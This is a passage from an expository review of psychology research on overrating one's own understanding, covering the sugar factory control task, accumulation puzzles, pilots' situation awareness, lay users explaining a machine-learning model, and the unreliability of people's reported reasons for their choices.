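Interesting material can also widen the gap by reducing what people learn. In one experiment, people heard a lecture on how lightning forms. Those whose lecture included asides, such as how many Americans lightning kills each year, later recalled fewer details of the process than those who heard it without the asides.

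### Knowledge that belongs to other people

Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb (2016) told people about newly discovered natural phenomena without explaining any of them. Some read that scientists understood the phenomenon, and others read that scientists did not yet understand it. The first group rated their own understanding higher. The effect disappeared when the scientists understood the phenomenon but were keeping the explanation secret. People apparently count what others know as their own understanding only when they could in principle find it out.

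This evidence is unusually clean because nothing the participants knew about the phenomena could justify the difference in ratings. But it doesn't show how much other people's knowledge adds to a person's rating for a zipper, which she also has her own knowledge and experience of. The mistake is understandable, since for most purposes someone who can look up how a toilet flushes is nearly as well off as someone who already knows.

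Looking things up may raise ratings. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil (2015) had some people search the internet for explanations and then asked everyone how well they could explain unrelated topics. The people who had searched rated themselves higher. Fisher and his colleagues concluded that people confuse having access to information with knowing it. Meyers and colleagues list this confusion as one possible cause of the illusion and give the example of someone with an internet-connected phone.

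Drew Eliseev and Elizabeth Marsh (2023) replicated the result and narrowed down its cause. People who searched for explanations were more confident than people who read the same explanations without searching, so the explanations themselves did not cause the difference. But people who didn't search and instead saw a list of search results with short previews before reading were as confident as those who had searched. A preview makes the text that follows feel familiar, so some of the apparent confusion between one's own memory and the internet may be another effect of familiarity.

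### What people feel they ought to know

People may also rate themselves by what they think they should know. In earlier work, Gaviria and Corredor found that ratings dropped further for topics that people thought were more socially desirable to understand. For example, people thought it was more important to know about inflation than about the stock market, and they overestimated their understanding of inflation more. The association held after the researchers accounted for how familiar the topics were.

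In 2024, Gaviria and Corredor tested whether this is a quick, intuitive influence that careful thought would correct. They asked students in Colombia to rate their understanding of eight events in the country's recent history, such as the creation of the FARC guerrilla group in the 1960s. One group had to remember an irregular pattern of four coloured boxes and two nonsense syllables while rating each event, and had four seconds to answer. The other group had to remember only three boxes in a line and could take as long as they liked. Each student then explained one event and rated their understanding of it again. Some students explained an event that an earlier sample had considered desirable to understand, and the others explained one that sample had considered less desirable.

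Among the 255 students in the analysis, ratings fell by an average of 0.99 points. The desirability of the topic made no reliable difference, and neither did the combination of desirability and mental load. Students under heavy load lowered their ratings by 0.35 points more than the others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The two sets of events differed much less in desirability than they had before, so the failure to repeat the earlier result on desirability isn't decisive. Still, the evidence so far that people rate themselves by what they ought to know is inconsistent.

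Gaviria and Corredor then ran analyses they had not planned as hypothesis tests. In both groups, students who did worse on the memory tasks lowered their ratings more (r = −0.23 and −0.26). The researchers suggest that the load impaired memory, which in turn increased the illusion. The experiment can't establish that sequence, because they randomly assigned the heavy load but not how good students' memories were. The memory score also included questions that checked whether students had noticed which event they had just rated. Inattentive students would have done badly on those and may have given careless first ratings too. The statistical model of the sequence also fits the data poorly by the usual standards.

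Somewhat more evidence supports a link with reflective thinking. The Cognitive Reflection Test consists of problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one version, soup and crackers cost $4.50 together and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. Many people say the crackers cost 50 cents, but the answer is 25 cents. In Gaviria and Corredor's experiment, ratings dropped about a third of a point less for each additional correct answer on a test of three such problems. Philip Fernbach and his colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern for commercial products. In Zemla and Corral's first experiment, students who did better on the test gave lower initial ratings, but this relationship was absent in their second. None of these studies made anyone more reflective, so the results may reflect other differences between people who do well on the test and those who don't, such as how much they know.

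Feeling powerful doesn't seem to raise first ratings much. Körner and colleagues had some students imagine choosing a flatmate for a large apartment, while others imagined desperately needing a room in an unattractive one. The first group felt far more powerful, but their average first rating for devices was 2.61, compared with 2.53 for the others. Across their three studies, the correlation between power and the drop in ratings was only 0.07.

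Their data do contain a hint that effort matters. Five judges scored the participants' explanations on the same scale the participants used to rate themselves. In the second study, students who could win vouchers for doing well rated themselves 3.38 on average, and the judges scored them about the same. In the third, older adults whose chance of a voucher didn't depend on how well they did rated themselves 4.22 on average, and the judges gave them 2.92. The prize may have led the students to rate themselves more carefully or write better explanations, but the two groups also differed by more than 20 years in average age.

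### Training and expertise

Gaviria and Corredor report that, in a study by Matthew Fisher and Frank Keil (2016), graduates overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as the laws of thermodynamics or object-oriented programming, but not everyday ones such as how Wi-Fi works. Fisher and Keil's explanation was that graduates remember once knowing the subject but fail to notice how much of the detail they have since forgotten.

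Gaviria and Corredor's results look like a counterexample. Students who had taken or were taking university courses on Colombian history lowered their ratings by about half a point less than students who hadn't. Forgetting could reconcile the two findings, because the Colombian students were still at university and many would have studied the material recently. Their courses had probably also made them write explanations of the kind the experiment asked for. However, none of them was a history student, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people rate themselves in their main field.

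Forgetting can't be the only reason working scientists overrate their understanding, because they use their methods every week. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026) argue in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* that scientists usually understand less than they believe, and that a model that predicts well makes this worse. Their main example is linear regression, the fitting of a straight line to data, which most scientists use and think they understand.

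In 1967, the statistician Frederic Lord published a puzzle about a school that weighs its pupils at the start and end of the year. Individual children gain or lose weight, but the average weights of the boys and of the girls stay the same. One statistician concludes that nothing systematic has happened to either group. Another uses regression to compare boys and girls who started at the same weight, finds that the boys ended up heavier, and concludes that boys gained more.

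Lord thought the second conclusion absurd. Boys are heavier on average, so a boy and a girl of equal weight are likely to be a light boy and a heavy girl. By regression to the mean, his weight will tend to rise towards the boys' average and hers to fall towards the girls'. Shiffrin and colleagues add that the same analysis works equally well backwards. If one "predicts" the weights at the start of the year from those at the end, the boys again seem to gain more, which would mean that they lost more over the year.

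Respected statisticians have nevertheless defended the second conclusion ever since. Some say the causal question is ambiguous, so the dispute doesn't prove that anyone is under an illusion. The essay also reports no ratings to compare with what scientists know. It makes a plausible case that experts can use a method for years with a shallow grasp of it, but it can't show how many do or how much they overrate themselves.

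Expertise could raise the first rating. In the 1690s, Isaac Newton was asked which of three dice outcomes was the most likely. He calculated the right answer, but his explanation would have failed on slightly different versions of the problem. A scientist whose regressions give useful predictions has much the same grounds for confidence as a driver whose car starts every morning. She knows that the regressions work and how to use them, and she may mistake this for knowing why they work.

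### Ratings given after a task

In most of these experiments, people rated their understanding of devices they had not just used. Someone who rates her understanding after a task has fresh experience to draw on, which could make some of the same cues stronger.

The evidence is most direct for vivid viewing and searching online, because participants in those experiments rated themselves after watching or searching. Functional understanding probably also raises the first rating. A woman who has just taught her friend a board game, and seen him make a legal trade, has good evidence that she can use the rules. If she relies on that evidence when asked how the rules affect one another, she will rate herself too high. Her friend may also overrate himself because he can ask her whenever he gets stuck. Neither Zemla and Corral's students nor Sloman and Rabb's participants did such a task, so these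 are predictions from their results.

Watching a recording of the session could raise or lower her rating. Seeing herself explain the trading rule again may make it feel more familiar without teaching her anything new. She may also hear herself skip a step and realize that she can't fill it in, in which case the recording would work like the photograph of the dismantled stapler.

The memory of having once known something is the cue that a task is most likely to weaken. A graduate who rates her understanding of thermodynamics before trying to use it can go by the courses she passed. After she has spent half an hour trying to work out why a refrigerator warms the kitchen, she has probably noticed which parts she has forgotten.

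## Systems with feedback and delay: doing, saying and rating come apart

People running a system with feedback and delay may control it without being able to say how, misunderstand how it works, or overrate their understanding of it. These failures often occur together, but each needs its own evidence. Experiments with a simulated sugar factory mainly show how little people can say about what they have learned to do. A puzzle about a crowded shop shows that well-educated people misunderstand how a quantity builds up. People don't rate their understanding in either task, so evidence that they overrate it has to come from studies that compare such ratings with test scores.

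### Five turns in the sugar factory

Berry and Broadbent (1984), in *On the Relationship between Task Performance and Associated Verbalizable Knowledge*, studied people controlling simple computer simulations. In the best known, the player manages a sugar factory. On each turn she hires between 100 and 1,200 workers, in steps of 100, and the computer displays how much sugar the factory made, from 1,000 to 12,000 tons. She starts with 600 workers and 6,000 tons, and has to bring output to 9,000 tons and keep it there. Nobody tells her the rule, which is

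new output = 2 × workforce − previous output

with the workforce in hundreds and output in thousands of tons. If the result is above 12 or below 1, the computer sets it to that limit. It also moves the output up or down by 1,000 tons at random on about two turns in three, so researchers count anything from 8,000 to 10,000 tons as on target.

Without the random part, five turns might go like this:

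| Turn | Previous output | Workers hired | Calculation | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6,000 | 900 | 18 − 6 | 12,000 |
| 2 | 12,000 | 900 | 18 − 12 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 20 − 6 = 14, over the limit | 12,000 |
| 4 | 12,000 | 1,000 | 20 − 12 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 8,000 | 900 | 18 − 8 | 10,000 |

The same 900 workers produce 12,000 tons, then 6,000, then 10,000. Output depends as much on what the player did on earlier turns as on the current number of workers, so a player who looks only at the number of workers will find the factory erratic.

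Someone who knows the rule can work backwards from the target. Setting the new output to 9 gives a workforce of (previous output + 9) ÷ 2, which is halfway between the previous output and the target, as Dienes and Fahey point out in *The role of implicit memory in controlling a dynamic system*. At 12,000 tons, halfway is 10.5, so she should hire 1,000 or 1,100 workers. This goes against common sense, because the factory is making too much sugar, yet bringing output down to 9,000 tons takes more workers than the 900 who would hold it there.

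### What practice and instruction changed

Practice made Berry and Broadbent's participants better at controlling the simulations but no better at answering written questions about them afterwards. Explaining how the system worked improved their answers but not their control. People who received the explanation and also talked aloud during the task controlled the system better, although talking aloud without the explanation made no difference. Perhaps talking made them apply what they had just learned.

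A typical question gave the current workforce as 600 and the current output as 6,000 tons, and asked what would happen if the manager hired 900 workers. (The answer is 12,000 tons.) Berry and Broadbent also asked people to write down how they had tried to reach the target. Dienes and Berry (1997) report in *Implicit learning* that many left this blank and protested that they couldn't put it into words. Others wrote things like "increasing and decreasing the work force to change the sugar level", which describes what every player does.

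People who controlled the system better tended to answer fewer questions about it correctly. Buchner, Funke and Berry (1995), in *Negative Correlations between Control Performance and Verbalizable Knowledge*, report that Berry and Broadbent's ten correlations between control and answers averaged −0.31 and ranged from −0.80 to 0.21. Broadbent and his colleagues came to think that people learn in two ways. One is selective and takes effort, and people can report what they learn from it. The other is passively picking up which things go together.

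Participants in later experiments showed only modest skill. Dienes and Fahey trained 20 volunteers, who were on target in an average of 8.2 of their first 40 turns and 13.0 of their second 40. Buchner and colleagues simulated 5,000 managers who hired 900 workers on every turn, and these were on target in an average of 10.3 turns out of 30. That is about a third of the time, similar to the trained volunteers in their second 40 turns. In the table above, this policy would never hit the target, because output would alternate between 12,000 and 6,000 tons forever, but the random changes in the real task sometimes move output onto the target. So a manager can do about as well as an average practised player while ignoring the factory's behaviour. The 38 students in Buchner and colleagues' own first experiment did slightly worse than this policy, though they also scored lower than Berry and Broadbent's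 participants had.

Players also fail to carry their skill over to another task with the same rule. In Berry and Broadbent's other simulation, the player chooses how friendly to be to a computer character and tries to keep the character "very friendly". It uses the sugar factory equation, with friendliness in place of workers and sugar. Dienes and Berry cite a 1990 study by Squire and Frambach that found no transfer between the two tasks. A person who had worked out the rule and noticed that it still applied should have started the second task with an advantage.

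### Adding a delay of one turn

In 1988, Berry and Broadbent made two simpler versions of the task with the computer character to see what makes a system hard to describe. In both, the character's friendliness was the player's friendliness plus a fixed amount and a little random variation. In one version the character reacted to the player's latest move, and in the other to the move before that.

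Players could answer questions about the character when it reacted at once, but had trouble when its reaction was delayed by one turn. Halfway through, Berry and Broadbent told some players that the character was responding to them and that it might help to work out how. This advice improved control of the immediate version but harmed control of the delayed one. A player who looks for a link between her latest move and the latest reaction will find false patterns in the delayed version, because the two are related only through her own habits.

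Berry found in 1991 that watching someone else play also helped with the immediate version, but not with the original sugar factory or character tasks. Apparently, people can learn a visible relationship by watching, but need to take turns themselves to learn a hidden one. It is less clear that the two versions require different kinds of learning. David Shanks and R. E. A. Green argued in 1993 that the delayed task may simply be harder.

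### Instructions for somebody else

A written questionnaire may be a poor way to find out what players know. William Stanley and his colleagues (1989) instead stopped players of both simulations after every ten turns and asked them to explain aloud, in full, how to do the task. New players then tried to follow transcripts of these explanations, so the researchers could judge the instructions by how well they worked.

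Some of the original players improved suddenly, but it took about four more blocks, or 40 turns, before they gave instructions that helped new players. Dienes and Berry conclude that people act on new knowledge well before they can explain it. The players did eventually give useful instructions, so the experiment doesn't show that people can never explain this knowledge.

In the same year, Peter McGeorge and Mike Burton turned players' reported strategies into computer programs where they could and ran them. Only about a third of the players had described a strategy that did at least as well as they had. Using a program is fairer than giving the instructions to people, who may misread them or lose interest, but it is also harsher, because a person can fill in a step that the player thought too obvious to mention.

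Both experiments support the claim that people cannot fully describe what they can do. Stanley's players gave their instructions while the turns were still fresh in their minds, so forgetting can explain only a small part of what they left out.

### Did the questions miss what people knew?

The questionnaire results are open to a different objection, which Dienes and Berry credit partly to Sanderson's *Verbalizable knowledge and skilled task performance* (1989). A player may be able to control the factory without being able to predict what any given change will do. Suppose she has learned that 700 or 800 workers is right when output stands at 6,000 tons. She will reach the target, since these give 8,000 and 10,000 tons, but she may have no idea what 900 workers would do, which is what the questionnaire asks. A wrong answer wouldn't show that she has knowledge she can't express, because she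 may never have learned what 900 workers would do.

Even when Berry asked people which workforce to choose, they did no better than chance, which seemed to show that their knowledge was hidden. Marescaux, Luc and Karnas (1989) later asked similar questions but took some of the situations from each player's own game. People did better on situations they had been in themselves, provided the target was also the same. When shown a situation they had previously handled correctly, they gave the same response 57 percent of the time.

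This suggests that players learn what to do in particular situations, as if building a look-up table, without learning any general rule. Dienes and Fahey found further support for this idea in 1995. In their later experiment, they gave each of 20 volunteers all 12 possible levels of output and asked how many workers to hire. The volunteers chose a workforce that would reach the target for 26 percent of the levels they had met in training and 7 percent of those they had not, so their knowledge of even the familiar levels was incomplete.

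Dienes and Fahey also tested whether people remembered seeing each level. People recognized levels better than chance, but their responses were not measurably more or less accurate for the levels they recognized. With only 20 people, the study could have missed a weak link, although a reanalysis of the 1995 data gave the same result. If this result holds, it limits what people can report afterward about this kind of task. A player who hires the right number of workers at 4,000 tons without remembering having seen that level before has no remembered episode to report as her reason.

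Buchner and colleagues used the same idea to explain why good controllers answered fewer questions correctly. A player who keeps the factory near 9,000 tons sees the same few situations repeatedly, while a bad player's output varies across the whole range, so the bad player sees more of how the factory behaves, including more of what the questionnaire covers. In the second half of their first experiment, students who saw a greater variety of changes in output were on target less often (r = −0.40) and answered more questions correctly (r = 0.37).

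Part of the puzzle remains unsolved. In their data, the direct correlation between control scores and question scores was only −0.10, too weak to distinguish from zero. It strengthened to −0.73 in a subgroup of 28 students, but partly because the researchers had used the same two scores to form the subgroup, leaving out people who did well or badly on both. In a second experiment, they gave some of their 81 participants a new target in each of three blocks. This group saw more variety than the group with a constant target (39.5 different changes against 31.1) but answered fewer questions correctly (8.2 out of 24 against 9.7). Too much variety may leave people without enough repetition to remember anything.

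Five of the 38 students in the first experiment wrote that it was important to keep the workforce at about 900. This strategy works fairly well, but stating it would have scored no points on a questionnaire about how output changes. Marescaux (1997) reviewed this research in *Can Dynamic Control Task Knowledge be Communicated?* and concluded that people have conscious access to what they learn in the sugar factory task, and that there is little evidence for a strong split between what people can do and what they can say.

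The objections weaken the case for a separate store of unconscious knowledge, but they also give more reason not to treat skill as a sign of understanding. If good players mostly remember what worked at particular levels of output, they don't understand how the factory works, however well they run it. Patients with amnesia are an extreme example. Squire and Frambach found that they controlled the factory as well as other people in a first session and fell behind only in a second. The researchers suggest that by then the others had begun to build up knowledge they could state.

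None of these results show that players overrated themselves. Many said they were guessing or going by intuition, which, if anything, suggests modesty. When Dienes and Berry wrote their review, nobody had yet asked players of these simulations how confident they were in each decision.

### When is the shop fullest?

Players of the sugar factory task are not told its rule, so those who misunderstand it may only lack information. In *Why Don’t Well-Educated Adults Understand Accumulation?*, Cronin, Gonzalez and Sterman (2009) studied a failure to understand accumulation that occurs even when people are given all the information they need. Accumulation is how a quantity, such as the water in a bathtub or a nation's debt, rises or falls as things flow into and out of it.

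In the best-known version of the task, participants look at a graph with two lines showing how many people entered and left a department store each minute over 30 minutes. They say when the most people entered and when the most left, then when the most and the fewest people were in the store.

A shorter example, starting with 20 people in the store, shows how the last two questions work:

| Minute | Entering | Leaving | Change | In the store at the end |
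|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | +4 | 24 |
| 2 | 14 | 8 | +6 | 30 |
| 3 | 11 | 9 | +2 | 32 |
| 4 | 8 | 12 | −4 | 28 |

Entries peak in the second minute, and so does the gap between entries and exits. But the store keeps filling as long as more people enter than leave, so it is fullest at the end of the third minute. On a graph of entries and exits, this is where the two lines cross, so finding it takes no arithmetic.

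In repeated experiments with college students, more than 90 percent correctly answered the questions about entering and leaving, but fewer than half were right about when the store was fullest or emptiest. Many people seem to assume that the number of people inside rises and falls with the flow through the door. Cronin and colleagues call this the correlation heuristic.

Nearly everyone could read the graph well enough to find the minute when the most people entered, so an inability to read graphs can't explain the errors. Cronin and colleagues also ruled out lack of motivation, unfamiliar subject matter and limited mental capacity. People only have to name a minute, so the problem isn't that they know the answer but can't put it into words.

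Everyday experience doesn't correct this misunderstanding either. *Building Blocks of Dynamic Systems* describes an earlier study, from 2000, in which Sweeney and Sterman gave graduate students at MIT a graph of the water flowing into and out of a bathtub and asked them to sketch how much water the tub would hold over time. Only 36 percent got it right, although the students had presumably been running baths all their lives. Someone running a bath can watch the water and turn off the tap when there is enough, so she never has to infer the level from the flows. She can fill a bath successfully and still misunderstand accumulation, much as the sugar factory's managers can hit their target without knowing the rule.

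The experiments on accumulation show that people misunderstand the system, but not whether they overrate their understanding, because a student who picks the wrong minute may have been unsure of the answer. To measure overrating, a researcher needs to ask people to rate their understanding as well as test it.

### Rating one's grasp of a changing situation

Researchers have most often collected both test scores and self-ratings from pilots, drivers and other people who have to keep track of fast-moving events. They call a person's grasp of such events situation awareness. The engineer Mica Endsley divides it into perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and predicting what will happen next. A common test is to freeze a simulation partway through, blank the screens and ask people where everything is and what it is about to do. A simpler method is to ask people to rate their own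 awareness after the task.

In her meta-analysis *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020), Endsley combined studies that had used both objective and subjective measures. She found that people's ratings of their own awareness were only weakly related to how much they knew when tested. A supervisor who ranked operators by their self-ratings would therefore often put them in the wrong order.

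A weak relation doesn't show that operators overrate themselves, since it could be just as weak if they all rated themselves far too low, but by differing amounts. Still, there is good reason to expect them to err toward overconfidence in these tasks. A pilot who never noticed an enemy aircraft can't take it into account when he rates his awareness. His picture of the sky feels complete to him, as a drawing of a bicycle does to someone who has put the chain in the wrong place.

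The outcome of a task can also affect the rating. Mansikka, Virtanen and Harris note in *Retrospective Verbal Probing in Evaluation of Pilots’ Situation Models* that pilots who perform badly tend to attribute this to not having known enough. The rating therefore partly reflects the result, even though a pilot can lose with an excellent grasp of the situation or win by luck with a poor one. Mansikka and colleagues think that asking a pilot whether his picture of the situation matched reality is likely to produce "honest, but false results".

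They tested a method that checks a pilot's account against a recording. Twenty-eight F/A-18 pilots, with an average of 683 hours in the aircraft, each flew as a wingman in a simulated air battle that lasted just over seven minutes. The battle had three engagements, each more complicated than the last, but nobody told the pilots this. Afterwards, a flight instructor replayed the mission, paused it at relevant moments and asked 15 questions about each engagement. Five were about perception (did the pilot know which enemies his side was targeting?), five about comprehension (did he realize whether the flight was still following its plan?) and five about prediction (did the engagement end as he had expected?). The instructor asked follow-up questions to check that the pilot had really known what he reported, then compared his answers with the recording and gave one point for each match.

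On average, the pilots scored 38.18 out of 45. They got 93 percent of the points for perception and 90 percent for comprehension, but 72 percent for prediction.

| Points out of 5 | Engagement 1 | Engagement 2 | Engagement 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 4.79 | 4.57 | 4.57 |
| Comprehension | 4.86 | 4.54 | 4.07 |
| Prediction | 4.21 | 3.43 | 3.14 |

As the battle became more complicated, the pilots still saw nearly everything but became worse at predicting what would happen next. In the second and third engagements, at least one pilot scored zero for prediction. All the pilots flew the engagements in the same order, so tiredness could in principle have contributed, but seven minutes is short compared with their normal training.

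The pilots' scores may be too high. Each pilot answered with the recording in front of him, and someone who can see how an engagement ended may sincerely believe that he predicted it. The instructor's follow-up questions guard against this, but the study can't show how well they worked because it had no group that answered without the recording. Any such hindsight bias would matter most for prediction, where the pilots already did worst.

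The questions ask each pilot to judge himself, but Mansikka and colleagues report the points the instructor awarded, not how often the recording showed that a pilot was wrong when he thought he had been right. The study therefore doesn't measure overrating. Its results are evidence that even experienced pilots partly misunderstand a complicated fight, especially how it will develop. The evidence that a pilot's own rating poorly reflects how much he misunderstands comes from Endsley.

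### Rating a model and then having to show how it works

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Michael Chromik and his colleagues looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in people without technical training who were trying to understand a machine-learning model. Forty people took part in sessions with a researcher, and another 107 took part online. A spreadsheet-like display showed them how much each piece of information had raised or lowered individual predictions. From these cases, they had to work out how the model behaved in general.

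People rated their understanding, then had to demonstrate it, and rated it lower afterwards. Because they lowered their own ratings, this is more direct evidence of overrating than anything from the sugar factory or the department store. The model they studied was a mechanism with many interacting parts that they could see one case at a time. Unlike those systems, it didn't change in response to what they did, so they faced no feedback or delay.

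Each breakdown was easy to follow, which may be why people started out too confident. Someone who reads that a high income raised one person's score and a missed payment lowered another's understands those two predictions, but she doesn't yet know whether the same income would help a person who had missed a payment. The model may combine the two factors in a way that neither case reveals. The manager of the sugar factory is in a similar position when she sees 900 workers produce 12,000 tons and assumes that 900 workers will always produce that much.

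## How people rebuild the reasons for what they did

When Berry and Broadbent asked people how they had tried to control the sugar factory, many left the page blank. But people answer easily when asked why they liked a film or took a job, and their answers usually sound sensible. Psychologists have argued for about fifty years over where these answers come from.

### From the event to the sentence

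Suppose the woman with the board game began with the cards because they were on top of the box, and later slowed down because her friend had started to look lost. A researcher then asks her why she did these things.

She never paid attention to where the cards were lying, so she has no memory of it. She did pay attention to her friend's face, but may have forgotten it by now. She may not notice either gap. She knows the lesson went well because her friend made a legal trade. She also believes that beginners need something concrete, and that a person who slows down is usually being thorough. From this she can infer that she began with the cards to give him something to hold, and slowed down because the trading rule is important. Both reasons sound sensible, and she may mistake them for memories.

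Something similar happened within minutes in a 1931 experiment. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe how the psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. When people had been stuck for several minutes, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and they typically found this solution within 45 seconds.

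Maier immediately asked people how they had got the idea. Many said it had just dawned on them. A psychology professor said he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Even after persistent questioning, fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord. Maier had also shown some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he knew was useless. All of them said the twirling weight had helped and denied that the moving cord had. The twirling weight looks more like the solution, so it is a more believable cause.

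### Stockings, detergent and a job applicant

Nisbett and Wilson tested whether people make the same kind of mistake about everyday judgments. In one of their studies, 52 passers-by in a shop compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

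In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and then named the first example that came to mind in various categories. Those who had learned "ocean-moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of students giving the expected answer doubled from 10 to 20 percent. When explaining their answers, students almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand or that their mother used it.

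Some of those students were probably right about why they said Tide. If 10 percent would have said it anyway, about half of those who said it after learning the pair didn't need the cue, and a mother's laundry habits may well have been their reason. Nisbett and Wilson concede that their cues may often have been only one cause among several. Still, the students didn't mention a cause that changed how often the group as a whole said Tide.

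A third study, by Nisbett and Nancy Bellows, compared people's reports about their own judgments with outsiders' guesses. Women read the file of an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied whether the file said she was attractive, had excellent academic credentials, had been in a serious car accident, or had spilled coffee during the interview. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant on four qualities and said how each of the five factors had influenced each judgment. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such factors would influence their own judgments.

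For example, the researchers could calculate the coffee's real influence by comparing readers whose file mentioned it with readers whose file did not.

| Judgment | Correlation of readers' reports with outsiders' guesses | Correlation of readers' reports with real influences |
|---|---|---|
| How likeable she was | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.99 | 0.94 |
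| How flexible she would be | 0.77 | 0.11 |

The readers reported almost exactly what the outsiders guessed, whether or not it was true. They were accurate about intelligence, but so were the outsiders (0.98), presumably because everyone has much the same idea of what makes a person seem intelligent. These correlations compare group averages for only five influences, so each figure is rough.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded from such results that people often report causes by applying a widely shared cultural theory about what usually leads to what, rather than by remembering the process. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the guests may have asked himself why people enjoy parties, then checked that his worst enemies were not there. An observer with the same theory would give the same answer. Nisbett and Wilson thought that the plausible cause was often the real one, and that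 such answers were then correct.

They accepted that a person has special knowledge of her own mind, including what she was attending to, what she felt and what she planned, and that she often remembers intermediate results such as the professor's monkeys. But they thought she may lack access to how one thing led to another. They expected reports to become more stereotyped as time passes, because people forget what was present and invent things that fit their own theory of why they acted.

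Nisbett and Wilson also admit that they picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Most of the things they expected to influence people had no effect, and many of the things they expected not to matter did influence them. Their predictions were therefore no more accurate than their participants' reports.

### Explaining a choice one didn't make

In the stocking study, position influenced the shoppers as a group, but nobody can say which shoppers it influenced, so the reason any one of them gave might have been true. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be true. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, present this method as a way to continue Nisbett and Wilson's work, which they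 say no experimental programme had taken up.

Researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the person to explain the choice. On three of these occasions, he used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

Two participants saw through the trick because the experimenter performed it badly, which left 354 swaps to analyze. People noticed 46 of these (13 percent) at the time, and no more than 26 percent when Johansson and colleagues included every swap identified in an interview afterwards. People noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose, but they noticed swaps between dissimilar faces no more often than swaps between similar ones. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness." Hall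 (2010) reports a similar result for tastes and smells, where people detected no more than half of the swaps, even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

People then explained choices they had not made. Some pointed to a feature that only the swapped-in face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others gave a reason that fitted only their original choice, such as the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the photograph they now held. Many said things that could apply to either face. Independent judges, who didn't know which explanations followed a swap, found those explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices.

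The experiment shows that a researcher can't rely on confidence or detail to tell remembered reasons from invented ones. It doesn't establish that people invent their reasons for ordinary choices too, though Johansson and colleagues raise this possibility. Invented reasons could be hard to identify even if most reasons were remembered. The explanations that fitted only the original face also suggest that some people did remember something about their choice.

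The task may also have encouraged participants to invent reasons. Choosing between two strangers' faces matters little, so a participant may have no reason to remember why she preferred one. Someone explaining why she left a job has probably gone over her reasons many times. She may have distorted them in the process, but she doesn't have to make them up on the spot.

### Remembering what one expected

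A person who knows how something turned out may also misremember what she expected. Fischhoff and Beyth (1974), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, tested this when President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Before each visit, students in Israel estimated the probability of 15 possible outcomes, such as Nixon meeting Mao at least once. Between two weeks and several months later, the researchers unexpectedly asked them to recall their estimates. Students who couldn't remember an estimate were to give the one they would have made at the time. The students then said which outcomes they believed had happened.

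About three-quarters of the students tended to recall higher estimates than they had given for events they thought had happened. The proportion was 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after several months. For events they thought had not happened, only 57 percent tended to recall lower estimates, which is too close to half to be reliable. Researchers use the term hindsight bias for this tendency to see an outcome as more expected than it was.

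The instructions allowed students to reconstruct their estimates, so the experiment can't separate bad memory from bad guessing. But people asked about their past thinking usually do the same, remembering some of it and working out the rest. Fischhoff and Beyth suggest that people start from how likely the event seems now and don't adjust far enough towards how likely it seemed then. The effect also appears outside politics. Blank and his colleagues describe a later experiment in which Fischhoff taught people facts, such as where the story of Aladdin came from, and found that they misremembered their earlier confidence in a similar way.

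People can misremember their opinions in the same way. In a 1973 experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, George Goethals and Richard Reckman had high school students discuss busing, the policy of transporting children between schools to racially integrate the schools. One member of each group was secretly working for the researchers and argued against everyone else. Most of the students who had supported busing ended up opposing it. The researchers asked them to recall their original opinions and warned that they would check the answers. On average, these students remembered having opposed busing all along, and none of the students said the discussion had changed their mind.

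### Whether the experiments asked the right questions

Nisbett and Wilson's critics mostly accepted that people had given wrong answers but disputed what those answers showed. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalyzed the job applicant study and found evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasoning. They argued that psychologists should ask when people have such access instead of whether they have it.

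Ericsson and Simon objected that the experimenters had often asked participants about things they had never attended to. A shopper who never thought about the position of the stockings can't retrieve a thought about it, so their model of memory predicts her denial. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether she could report the thoughts she did have.

This reply fits the stockings study well but needs more care for the word pairs, since the students had attended to those long enough to memorize them. They had not attended to the link between the ocean and the detergent. Nisbett and Wilson could agree, because they too think people have access to what they attend to but not to such links. The two sides differ less about memory than about how often the answer to an ordinary "why" question is something the person never had in mind.

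Many of the questions also required comparisons that nobody could have remembered. A woman who read that the applicant had spilled coffee was asked how much this had changed her liking for the applicant. She had to estimate how much she would have liked the applicant without the spill, but she had never read that version. Even if she remembered every thought she had while reading, she would still need a theory to make that estimate.

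Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, propose four standards for any test of awareness. The test should be unaffected by irrelevant pressures, such as a wish not to look foolish. It should cover what actually drove the behaviour, come as soon as possible after it, and give people good cues for remembering. Following Smith and Miller, they argue that the stocking study fails because the researchers asked about the wrong cause.

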